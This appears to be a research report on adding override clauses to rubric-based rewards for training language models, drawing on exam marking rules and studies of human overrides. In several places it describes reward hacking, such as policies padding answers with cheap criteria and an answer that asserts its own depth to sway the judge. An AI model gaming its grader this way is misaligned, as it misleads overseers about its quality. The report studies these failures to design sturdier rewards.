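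However, any published description of excellence gives people something to practise. In *AP Reader Reflection*, Jurkiewicz (2026) describes teaching students to apply a range of critical approaches to earn the sophistication point. Most of his students earn it on untimed work, and more than half on at least one timed essay in class, but only 10% earn it on the prose essay in the exam. He attributes the drop in the exam to the time this method takes. Marking may also be more generous in class than in the exam, although he doesn't raise that possibility. A policy in training makes far more attempts than any student and gets a score for each, so it is likely to find the easiest way to meet each description.

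An opinion piece in Inside Higher Ed raises a different objection, that a quality nobody can teach should not decide who gets opportunities. It asks AP readers to give the sophistication point to everyone or to no one. The argument about fairness to students doesn't apply to a language model, but a related worry does, because rewarding a quality that a judge can't identify reliably mostly adds noise. The proposed remedy would also remove the point's influence on training, since a point that every answer receives cancels out under GRPO.

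Scale limits how much supervision is possible. Miller (2021) reports in *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* that 1,547 readers scored 321,029 students that year. Each student wrote three essays, so readers marked about 620 essays each on average, assuming one reader per essay. A board in this position has to let ordinary readers award the point, and a developer faces the same pressure in a training run.

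### The open row in North Rhine-Westphalia

In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, examiners mark history papers for the Abitur, the school-leaving examination, on a grid of criteria, each with a maximum number of points. The school ministry's template for the marking instructions, *Unterlagen für die Lehrkraft* (Schulministerium NRW), ends the grid for each of the three tasks with an open row that credits a candidate who "meets a further task-related criterion". This row is worth 2 points in the first task and 4 in each of the others.

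This trigger is almost the reverse of the one in AP English Literature. The merit must be relevant to the task and missing from the list, but it need not be exceptional, so a sound but unremarkable observation about the historical source could qualify. AP readers could reward only exceptional work, but the quality they rewarded was already on the scale. Unanticipated excellence has to be both exceptional and missing from the rubric.

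*Abiturprüfung 2020 Geschichte, Grundkurs* (2020), the paper for the basic history course, includes a question that asks candidates to interpret a speech from 1919 about the German revolution. In all three of the question's tasks, the listed criteria add up to the maximum score without the open row. The first task has six listed criteria, worth 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 16 points, for a maximum of 26. The maximum is 28 for the second task and 26 for the third. The open rows' points appear in brackets, and the marking form leaves their space in the column of maximum points blank.

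The open row can therefore almost certainly only make up for points missed elsewhere in the same task. A candidate with 20 of the 26 points could rise to 22, one with 25 could gain one point, and one with all 26 could gain nothing. This reading rests on the arithmetic, since neither the paper nor the template states it explicitly. The table for converting points to grades also stops at 100, which suggests that the total can't go higher.

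The three open rows together can add at most 10 of the 100 points. Most grade steps are five points wide, so a candidate who gained all 10 would usually move up two steps, for example from 65 points (a strong "satisfactory") to 75 (a "good"). Ten points are too few to turn a failing paper into an outstanding one.

The examiner must also name the merit by writing the criterion on the two dotted lines under each open row. Separate columns record the points given by the first, second and third markers, so the second marker can see what the first one credited and decide whether the paper deserves it. The justification takes only a line to write, but it is more specific than any required by the other rules discussed here.

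The ministry also tries to limit the need for the open row. Schulministerium NRW's *Vorgaben für die Konstruktion von Aufgaben für die schriftliche Abiturprüfung*, its rules for setting history papers, requires criteria open enough to accept sensible solutions from students with different preparation. The criteria guide the marker and are not model answers. A criterion normally carries no more than six to eight points, and a larger one needs a description of what earns half and full credit. The description for the 16-point criterion gives 8 points for an accurate summary of the speech and 16 for a structured summary that brings out its main points and line of argument. Examiners therefore use most of their judgement in applying broad criteria and need the open row less.

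### Guidance from English examination boards

Exam boards in England rely more on flexible criteria than on exceptions. AQA's *The anatomy of a mark scheme* (2019) explains how examiners mark longer answers. Each question comes with a description of several levels of performance and a list of points students might make. AQA says the list is not exhaustive and that examiners "must credit other valid points". A student can reach the highest level without covering every point on the list.

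This resembles an override, but it only defines what may count as evidence for a level. An unlisted point about a magazine cover earns credit because it shows the analysis the level describes. A rubric for a language model could do the same, with a broad criterion such as "deals with any symptom that makes the plan unsafe" and a list of examples. Answer B would then earn the point in the ordinary way. However, the judge would have to interpret a broad criterion for every answer, and judges already tend to give credit too readily.

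When an answer is strong in some places and weak in others, AQA also tells examiners to choose the level that fits best overall and use the stronger or weaker parts to settle the mark within it. An answer that is mostly at level 3 with a little at level 4 gets a mark near the top of level 3. In a nine-mark media studies question, level 2 covers 4 to 6 marks, so one excellent passage in an answer that is mostly at level 2 could raise its mark to 6 but not to 7. The most such a passage can add is the difference between the mark the answer would otherwise get and the top mark in its level.

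Before marking begins, AQA's examiners read a sample of scripts, discuss answers that the mark scheme does not cover and agree how to treat them. An examiner who later finds an unusual answer that nobody has raised must refer it to the Lead Assessment Writer, who prepared the scheme. Agreed changes go into the scheme that everyone uses, so the next student who has the same idea gets the same credit. By contrast, an AP reader's decision to raise a score applied only to that essay.

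Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2017), for an international English language exam, comes closest to ruling out an override. Examiners should give full marks "if the answer matches the mark scheme" and zero if it earns no credit under the scheme. They should also mark the first and last candidates exactly alike. Even an extraordinary answer can earn marks only under the scheme, and an examiner who is unsure how to apply it must ask the team leader.

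The same document still leaves examiners considerable room for judgement. For a six-mark question asking which of two texts the candidate prefers, Pearson Edexcel tells examiners to look out for unusual responses that are supported by evidence. For a creative writing task, it gives no list of expected content because candidates may interpret the title as they like. Examiners instead use general descriptions, the highest of which refers to "compelling" and fully developed ideas. An excellent response that nobody predicted can earn full marks under that description, so it doesn't need an exception.

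Pearson Edexcel, AQA and College Board all tell examiners to reward what students do well. This tells examiners to look for merits before faults, but it is not an override, because they still cannot exceed what the scale allows. A developer who puts "reward what the answer does well" into a judge's instructions should state whether it permits an override, because a model could reasonably read the phrase either way.

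### Special prizes at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad recognises exceptional work without changing its score. School students attempt six problems worth seven points each. A complete and correct proof earns all seven, regardless of how elegant it is or whether the problem's author had thought of the method. The jury can also give a special prize for a solution that is outstandingly elegant or generalises the problem well. Such prizes have become very rare. Iurie Boreico of Moldova received one in 2005 for a short proof of an inequality.

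Separating the two decisions protects the ranking, because no contestant loses a medal if the jury's taste is eccentric one year. This works partly because the points already cover what matters most, whether the proof is correct. In the knee example, the points do not cover what matters most, and a prize for B would still leave A in first place.

A prize also motivates students even though it adds no points, because they value the honour. But a commendation outside the reward does not affect a policy until someone uses it to change the rubric or the training data.

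### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Trigger | Size | Who decides | Reason owed | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP raise, until 2019 | Exceptionally good writing | 1 point on a nine-point scale | Any reader | None stated | Probably a table leader |
| AP sophistication point, since 2020 | One of four listed qualities, as part of the argument | 1 of 6 points | Any reader | None stated | Table leader |
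| North Rhine-Westphalia's open row | A further merit relevant to the task | 2, 4 and 4 points, apparently within each task's maximum | Each marker | The criterion, in writing | Second and sometimes third marker |
| AQA's credit for unlisted points | A valid point missing from the list | Whatever the level descriptions allow | Examiner, or the Lead Assessment Writer if the answer is unusual | None stated | Referral of new cases |
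| AQA's best fit | Some work from a higher level | Up to the top of the current level | Examiner | Notes on the script | None stated |
| Pearson Edexcel's unusual responses | Evidence justifies the response | Up to the question's maximum | Examiner, or the team leader if in doubt | None stated | None stated |
| Olympiad special prize | Outstanding elegance or a good generalisation | No points | Jury | None in the score | None needed for the ranking |

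When boards let ordinary examiners add points for something outside the criteria, they keep the addition small. None of these rules is a full override, so a developer who wants one won't find an example here. Boards may have avoided full overrides for reasons that matter less in AI training, such as appeals from students.

### Three draft clauses for the knee question

The three clauses below are for the rubric about walking after a knee replacement. They use the same trigger, which combines the AP requirement of exceptional quality with North Rhine-Westphalia's requirement that the merit not already be on the rubric's list. The trigger also excludes common imitations, as the AP sophistication row does.

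> An exceptional merit is correct advice that no criterion credits and that changes what the person should do next. A competent doctor would also consider it more important than the criteria the answer fails to meet. Tone, style, length, and an answer's claims about its own depth, originality or care do not count, nor does a warning that leaves the rest of the advice unchanged.

Answer B's warning meets this definition, but answer C's paragraph about itself does not. The last condition deals with answers that only superficially resemble B. For example, an answer might correctly say that clots can follow surgery, then tell the man to start walking further tomorrow. Mentioning clots in this way does nothing to protect him.

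The trigger depends on what a competent doctor would think, and the judge can only estimate that. A more objective test would have to list the dangers in advance, and the override would then be unnecessary.

The first clause is a full override:

> If the judge finds an exceptional merit, it must refer the answer to a stronger model or a person. That reviewer may replace the rubric score with any score up to 10. The judge must quote the passage that shows the merit, name the closest criterion and explain why that criterion does not cover the merit.

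This clause can put B first. The referral follows the English boards' principle that a larger exception needs a more senior decision. However, the reviewer has a wide choice of scores and no description of what separates an 8 from a 10. A developer could fix the new score in advance, but then a life-saving warning and a lesser merit would receive the same score.

The second clause is a capped bonus:

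> If the judge finds an exceptional merit, it must add 1 point to the rubric score. No answer can receive more than one such point, and the total cannot exceed 10. The judge must write the merit as a new criterion and quote the passage that meets it. It must then give the point to every answer to the same question that meets the criterion.

Here the judge can act alone, because a mistake changes the score by at most one point. The written criterion comes from the German marking form, and the clause's last sentence makes it apply generally, as a change to AQA's mark scheme does. Having to write a criterion should also make it harder for the judge to credit C's claim, since another judge can check any answer for "advises a medical examination of the swollen calf today" but not for "shows a deeper understanding". The clause uses "must" because letting the judge withhold a deserved point would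 make the reward less consistent.

The third clause is a separate commendation:

> If the judge finds an exceptional merit, it must record the passage and its reason in a separate list. The score stays the same. Before the next training run, a person must review the list and decide whether to change the rubric.

This combines the Olympiad's prize with AQA's practice of revising the scheme. A false commendation wastes a reviewer's time but does not reward the policy. However, B keeps its low score for the whole current run, even if the judge recognised its merit on the first day.

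The clauses would give the following scores out of 10. The last column shows the result if whoever makes the decision wrongly believes C's confident paragraph.

| Clause | A | B | C | C after a false override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Full override | 9 | Up to 10 | 5 | Up to 10 |
| Capped bonus | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Separate commendation | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The capped bonus separates B from C but leaves B three points behind A, because a small bonus cannot correct a large error in the rubric. Putting B ahead would take a bonus of 5 points, half the scale, which would carry nearly the same risk as a full override.

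A ceiling like the one AP used for poor writing would do more. The developer could add a rule that no answer can score above 3 if following it would expose the person to serious, avoidable harm. A and C would then fall to 3, because each gives a walking plan to a man with a possible blood clot and ignores his calf. B would come first with its original 5 points, without an override. But the judge would have to notice what A leaves out, which is harder than checking a passage that B contains.

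## How human exceptions to a scoring rule have turned out

In the main studies of hiring and criminal justice, people who departed from a scoring rule usually did worse than the rule. Researchers in those fields can check decisions against later outcomes, such as whether a new employee stays or a person on probation reoffends. An essay has no such outcome, so research on examiners can show how they use written criteria but not whether they were right to raise a mark.

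### How examiners use written criteria

Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, asked twelve lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each graded two essays or similar assignments by their own students. Almost all of them judged the work as a whole, and none combined marks for separate elements. A lecturer typically noticed strengths and weaknesses while reading, placed the work in a class such as an upper second, and then looked for reasons to settle the exact percentage.

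Of the twelve lecturers, four had no written criteria to hand, and two had them but didn't use them to decide the grade. The other six mostly used them at the end, to refine or defend a mark they already had in mind. When lecturers consulted the criteria while reading, they tended to check whether something was present rather than how good it was.

The researchers found little sign of lecturers deliberately going beyond the criteria. One lecturer gave a student some credit for a passage on levels of history, remarking that the criteria did not cover this. Such exceptions may have been rare because the lecturers never worked out a score from the criteria alone, so they had no such score to depart from.

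Two-thirds of the lecturers also compared the work with other students' work. After grading the second assignment, one decided he had marked the first too low and changed the marks to widen the gap. Having two assignments to grade may have encouraged such comparisons, and the sample of twelve volunteers, half of them in teacher education, was small and unusual. But if "exceptional" partly means "better than what I have just read", the same answer could earn an override when read after weak answers but not after strong ones.

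If a clause demands a written reason, examiners with these habits may decide first and then write a reason that defends the decision but didn't influence it. Bloxham and colleagues don't think the lecturers were cynical, and they suggest that using criteria afterwards may be the only practical way to apply them to complex work. A second marker can still check whether the stated reason is true, but having to write one may not make the first marker more careful.

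Examiners also differ in what they look for. Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues, in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, studied 24 experienced assessors in four subjects using a form of the repertory grid, which draws out the qualities people notice when they compare examples. The assessors chose different criteria, ranked them differently and scored work differently on them. Among the historians in this group, den Outer, Bloxham and colleagues (2015) identified five factors in how they used criteria that made marking inconsistent. They concluded that discussing standards together may help, but some variation is inevitable. One historian's exception might therefore reflect that historian's priorities more than a merit colleagues would recognise.

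In *'You can see the quality in front of your eyes'*, Bloxham reviews the explanation that such differences arise because each assessor builds a personal framework of standards from experience, colleagues' marking and the student work they have seen. Some scholars therefore regard disagreement between markers as a difference of perspective rather than an error. Bloxham accepts much of this account of how marking works, but doubts that it can satisfy students who want fair and reliable grades. It would not satisfy a developer either, since training needs consistent rewards.

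Adding a second marker does not necessarily make marking more reliable. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from SEDA, a British association concerned with university teaching, describes marking studies that a president of the British Psychological Society ran in his own degree programme. It reports that marking remained unreliable despite carefully specified criteria, and that second markers made it less reliable and external markers much less reliable, because they brought new standards. These studies do not show whether examiners agree more under holistic or analytic marking. Testing that would require the same examiners to mark the same scripts both ways.

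### The broken-leg case

The standard argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The formula was built properly, but broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them.

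The broken leg example is persuasive because the missing fact is decisive and easy to check. A feeling that the professor looked tired would not justify an exception. In the knee example, answer B's warning about a clot is like the broken leg, and answer C's claim to a deeper understanding is like that feeling.

Meehl generally favoured formulas over unaided judgement. One can accept that "broken-leg" cases exist, where an unusual fact justifies overriding the formula, and still doubt that people can tell them apart from ordinary cases that merely feel special.

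### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers' exceptions to a hiring test turned out at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated 48% of them green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the firms adopted the test covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

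The researchers mainly measured how long people stayed in the job, a narrow measure of quality. It mattered to these firms because the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test made people stay about a quarter longer, so the ratings were informative.

A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. To compare managers fairly, the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in each pool. This rate averaged 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose time in the job was 6–7% shorter.

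The exceptions weren't necessarily mistakes, because some managers may have faced unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. Green applicants who were passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when red applicants were hired first. The green applicants passed over for them stayed about 14% longer, and the yellow ones about 12% longer. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up long service for better work. Among the one-quarter of hires with data on output per hour, more exceptions did not go with noticeably higher output.

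The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions were probably second choices after a green applicant declined. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. The study also compared managers who chose to make more or fewer exceptions, rather than assigning discretion at random.

Its model explains why the number of exceptions says little about a manager's skill. A manager values hiring applicant *i* at

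$$U_i=(1-k)\,a_i+k\,b_i$$

where *aᵢ* is the applicant's worth to the firm and *bᵢ* is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression of talent. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how far such things sway the decision. The manager doesn't observe *aᵢ* directly, only a noisy impression of it, *sᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *εᵢ*. Managers make more exceptions if they are more biased, but also if their impressions are more accurate, and only the results can tell the two apart. The same is true of a judge that grants many overrides. It may be perceptive, or easily impressed.

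The model also shows how much the reliability of an impression matters. The best estimate of a yellow applicant's worth, given the manager's impression, is

$$E[a_i\mid s_i]=\mu_Y+\lambda\,(s_i-\mu_Y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here μ*_Y* is the average worth of yellow applicants, σ*ₐ*² is the variance in worth among applicants with the same rating, and σ*_ε*² is the variance of the noise. The noisier the impression, the smaller λ becomes and the closer the estimate should stay to the average.

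Suppose green applicants are better than yellow ones by one standard deviation (σ*ₐ*) on average, and an unbiased manager compares yellow applicants with an average green one. The manager should prefer the yellow applicant about 13% of the time if λ = 0.8, and about 1% of the time if λ = 0.2. A manager whose impressions have λ = 0.2, but who treats them as if λ were 0.8, would prefer the yellow applicant 29% of the time, and the evidence would justify fewer than 1 in 20 of those choices. Even without favouritism, then, overconfidence can make a large majority of exceptions bad ones.

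### Officers who changed offenders' risk levels

American federal probation officers score people under their supervision on 15 factors to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. The score places each person in one of four risk levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. An officer who disagrees with the level can override it. *Betting Against the Odds* describes this kind of override as a compromise between statistical and clinical approaches to risk.

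*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers changed the risk level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. The researchers compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted arrest within two years, using the AUC. This is the chance that a person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a person without one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

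| Reason for the override | Share of everyone assessed | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 10.6% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The AUC figures cover only the people whose level changed. Most of the overall decline came from the policy on sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the people under that policy to the highest level, which removed the distinctions between them. This was closer to a blanket rule than to individual judgement, so the discretionary row is the better comparison for an override clause. It shows a smaller decline.

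The study doesn't rule out that closer supervision prevented some offences, which would make a correct decision to raise someone's level look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But both sets of levels describe the same people, so the two rates had to match whatever effect supervision had.

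The officers' reasons are more damaging, because over half of them concerned things the score had already counted, such as drug problems and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. It happened even though officers had to justify each discretionary override in detail and get a supervisor's approval. An AI judge could do the same by granting an override for thoroughness that the listed criteria had already rewarded. The draft full override requires naming the closest criterion, which makes double-counting easier to spot. But it also relies on approval by someone more senior, which did not stop the officers from double-counting.

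Other studies found similar results, with some variation. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people in Canada. Cohen and colleagues report that officers changed the risk level of 237 of them, lowering it for 144 and raising it for 93, and that accuracy fell among those 237. Since most of these changes lowered the level, excess caution can't be the whole explanation. *An Examination of the Professional Override*, on a risk tool used in Ontario, found overrides in 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of which raised the risk level, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, by contrast, the decline in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

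Cohen and colleagues still advise against banning overrides, because officers who could not overrule the score might ignore it or enter false answers to get the level they wanted. Sadler described teachers who do something similar, quietly crediting an unlisted merit under another heading. Developers of risk tools have suggested keeping overrides below 10% of assessments, and perhaps as low as 2% or 3%, but nobody has worked out the best rate.

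### Small adjustments to a forecast

This concern about cooperation is a separate argument for exceptions, and it can hold even if most exceptions are wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Accurate forecasts earned them a bonus.

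Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. Both groups that could make changes had smaller errors than the group that couldn't. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. That share was 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 71% with a limit of 5 points and 68% with a limit of 2.

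Accuracy rose because more people used the model, not because their changes improved its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people's adjustments to such forecasts often make them worse. An examination board might be able to get examiners to accept a rubric by giving them even a very small power to adjust marks. But a developer doesn't need to win a model judge's cooperation, so an override for a judge is justified only if it makes the scores more accurate.

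Another group in the first experiment saw the model's forecast before giving their own and could depart from it as much as they liked. They stayed within about 8 points of it on average, and none of them was off by more than 28 points on average. Seeing the rule's answer first seems to prevent wild departures, but it might also discourage a large departure that a real broken leg would justify.

### What carries over to grading

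Exceptions are most likely to help when the person making them has reliable information that the rule lacks and finds out how earlier exceptions turned out. The hiring managers had information from interviews, but they rarely supervised the people they hired, which limited their chances to learn from mistakes. Probation officers did follow people over time, but if someone stayed out of trouble after an officer raised their risk level, the officer couldn't tell whether the extra supervision had worked or had never been needed.

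Examiners have better information than either group because they can read the whole answer, which the rubric's author had not seen when writing the criteria. They also have more room to improve on the rule, since a rubric contains only what its author thought of, whereas the hiring test was built from data on how workers had performed. Hoffman and colleagues warn that discretion may be more valuable in complex work. They cite research in which reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that CVs and other metrics had missed. Grading an essay is closer to reviewing proposals than to hiring for a call centre.

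Examiners don't get good feedback on their accuracy. A moderator may tell them that a colleague would have given a different mark, but nothing that happens later shows who was right, so examiners can come to agree with each other without becoming more accurate.

Like the examiner, a model judge has the main advantage of reading an answer that the rubric's author never saw. It probably cannot use this advantage well, because a judge such as GPT-4o-mini often disagrees with stronger models even about single criteria. Its λ for exceptional quality in the hiring model may be low, in which case it should depart from the rubric very rarely. It may also have less medical knowledge than the stronger model that wrote the rubric. These are reasons to expect poor overrides, but none of the human studies tested a language model, and a model's errors need not resemble a manager's or an officer's. The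 managers and officers also did not face a policy that adapts to whatever its judge rewards.

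## Turning the clause into a reward

An override clause changes a policy only after a formula turns the judge's decision into a number. Repeated searches found no published training run with an explicit upward override, though one may exist. A developer so far has to choose the formula using arithmetic and experiments on related rewards, mainly ones in which the judge gives a single overall score.

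### Five formulas

Let *R* be the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and let *E* be the override verdict, which is 1 if the judge grants an exception and 0 otherwise. *R′* is the reward that the policy receives. For a full override with a new score *S*, the reward is:

$$R'=(1-E)\,R+E\,S$$

A reviewer can choose *S* for each answer, or the developer can fix it in advance. With *S* = 1, every exception gets the top mark, however low its rubric score was.

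For a capped bonus of size *c*, it is:

$$R'=\min(1,\;R+c\,E)$$

The third option puts an open criterion inside the rubric, with its own weight *w*₀:

$$R'=\frac{w_1s_1+\dots+w_Ks_K+w_0E}{w_1+\dots+w_K+w_0}$$

This resembles the open row in North Rhine-Westphalia's history papers, except that the open criterion also raises the maximum. If ten listed criteria and the open one are worth a point each, an ordinary answer that meets all ten scores 10 out of 11, or 0.91. The difference hardly matters under GRPO. Writing *W* for the total weight of the listed criteria, the formula becomes

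$$R'=\frac{W}{W+w_0}\left(R+\frac{w_0}{W}E\right)$$

The fraction in front is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when GRPO turns rewards into advantages. An open criterion is therefore equivalent to a bonus of *w*₀/*W* (0.1 in this example) without a ceiling.

A weighted blend mixes the rubric score with a holistic score *H*, also from 0 to 1:

$$R'=(1-\alpha)\,R+\alpha\,H$$

The blend has no trigger, because every answer receives a holistic score, which can lower the reward as well as raise it. Suppose the judge in the knee example gives an *H* of 1 to answer B, which includes the warning about the clot, and 0.4 to answer A, the thorough plan that doesn't address the calf. B comes first only if α is above 0.4. At α = 0.5, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.65. But if C's paragraph about its own depth leads the judge to give C an *H* of 0.8, C also scores 0.65 and ties with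 A.

Finally, the judge can read the question, the answer and the whole rubric and return one number:

$$R'=J(\text{question},\ \text{answer},\ \text{rubric})$$

No formula limits how the judge reaches this number, so the judge already has informal discretion to reward a merit that the rubric omits. Nobody can tell from the number whether the judge did.

| Option | Largest possible gain | Can it lower a score? | Can a developer count the exceptions? |
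|---|---|---|---|
| Full override | 1 − *R* | Not if *S* is at least *R* | Yes |
| Capped bonus | *c* | No | Yes |
| Open criterion | In effect, *w*₀/*W* | Only by raising the maximum | Yes |
| Weighted blend | α(1 − *R*) | Yes | No, but *H* can be compared with *R* |
| One overall score | No fixed limit within the scale | Yes | No |

### An overall score instead of a sum

Gunjal and colleagues tested both a weighted sum, which they call explicit aggregation, and a single overall score, which they call implicit aggregation. For the overall score, GPT-4o-mini read all the criteria with their importance labels and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The prompt told it to consider the criteria "holistically" and to base the rating on how well the answer satisfied them. This explicitly let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria. The prompt did not mention merits outside the list, though the judge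 could still let them influence its score.

The researchers compared this with two rewards that use no rubric. In one, Direct-Likert, the judge saw only the question and the answer and rated the answer from 1 to 10. In the other, Reference-Likert, it compared the answer with a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

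| What the judge saw when rating an answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

All three rubric rows use the overall score, so they show that a judge with discretion does better when it has a rubric, but not that the overall score beats a sum. Gunjal and colleagues report that the overall score gave the strongest results in their main comparison, and they call fixed weights brittle. However, they present the HealthBench results only in a chart, without exact figures. GPT-4o-mini also both supplied the training rewards and graded the trained models. They note that the sum offers more control and is easier to interpret, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

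The benefit of the rubric also depended on the judge. In a separate comparison of four judges, policies trained with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge scored 22.0% when the judge had no rubric and 26.7% when it had one. With GPT-4o-mini the scores were 25.3% and 27.9%, and with Qwen-14B-Instruct they were almost equal.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer a clinician-approved answer to a version that a model had deliberately worsened. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and helped small ones most. So a rubric helps a judge notice when a good answer has been made worse, but none of these experiments tested whether a judge can recognise an unusual merit in an answer that misses half the criteria.

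### Judging all the criteria in one call

A judge can be given the whole rubric and still score each criterion separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared a judge that assessed each criterion in a separate call with one that returned a verdict on every criterion in a single call. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as judge, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

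The single call produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were small. It made the verdicts less accurate in 7 of 8 settings. In all 8, it increased the share of groups in which every answer received the same reward, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. The weaker judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

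We can learn little from these results about whether an overall score is a good reward, because the single call did not produce one. They suggest that asking for the override verdict in the same call as the ten criteria is risky with a weak judge. Asking for *E* in a separate call would keep the judge's leaning toward an exception from influencing the ordinary verdicts. That call would still need to include the rubric, because the judge has to decide whether a criterion already covers the merit.

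Rao and Callison-Burch's (2026) open-source grading framework, *Autorubric*, judges each criterion in a separate call by default, to reduce halo effects and stop judges from confusing one criterion with another. One of their tests is also relevant to the weighted blend. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and user satisfaction, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time, though it was usually within one step. Because the test had only one yes-or-no criterion, Rao and Callison-Burch don't conclude that yes-or-no criteria are generally more reliable. But a holistic score is also a graded judgement of a broad quality, and in a blend its errors would affect every answer.

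The order in which the judge writes also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that training produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before its explanation. Judges that gave the verdict first were more likely than those that explained first to credit criteria an answer met, but also to credit criteria it missed. That trade-off may be good for ordinary criteria but probably isn't for an override, because false overrides do more damage than missed exceptions. The judge should therefore write down the merit before it decides.

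### When cheap criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has the best direct comparison of an overall score with a weighted sum. It argues that a sum lets an answer miss the decision that matters and recover the points with easy extras. For example, a correct decision about emergency care may earn as much as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. When the two earn the same, training a policy to maximise expected reward does not favour the correct decision over the reminder.

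They checked this incentive before training anything, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Answer A in the knee example gains in the same way, since it loses no points for ignoring the calf.

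The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the kind that the training reward used. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets of criteria.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
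|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria grouped so that all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum raised coverage and cut appropriateness by more than half. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance did not appear until more than 2,000 characters in. Length alone did not explain the drop, since a version with 42% shorter answers scored 27.1 on appropriateness. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either.

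Replacing the sum with an overall score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost, without changing the criteria. This is the strongest evidence so far that some discretion in the judge can improve a rubric reward. But the judge could withhold credit from a padded answer as well as reward an unlisted merit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Since the researchers blame easy points for the collapse, most of the gain probably came from withholding credit, which an override that only raises scores couldn't do.

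The effect also varied by subject. In dialogue, the overall score again beat the sum in all three training runs. In science, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points under the sum, and neither the overall score nor simple grouping recovered more than 3.2 of those points. Scientific criteria often require a full derivation, and the researchers suggest that checking many such criteria at once overloads the judge.

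Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that how the criteria are combined is part of the cause. Omitted faults probably contribute too, because even the paper's best reward left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. Some of that gap may reflect the untrained model's caution, since its answers avoided many faults but missed most of the listed criteria.

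The researchers' own method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the knee example, that failure clause could take points from A, but B might lose even more. B would score zero if its five missed criteria were spread over every group. Strict grouping therefore makes false credit rarer but can make a missed exception worse.

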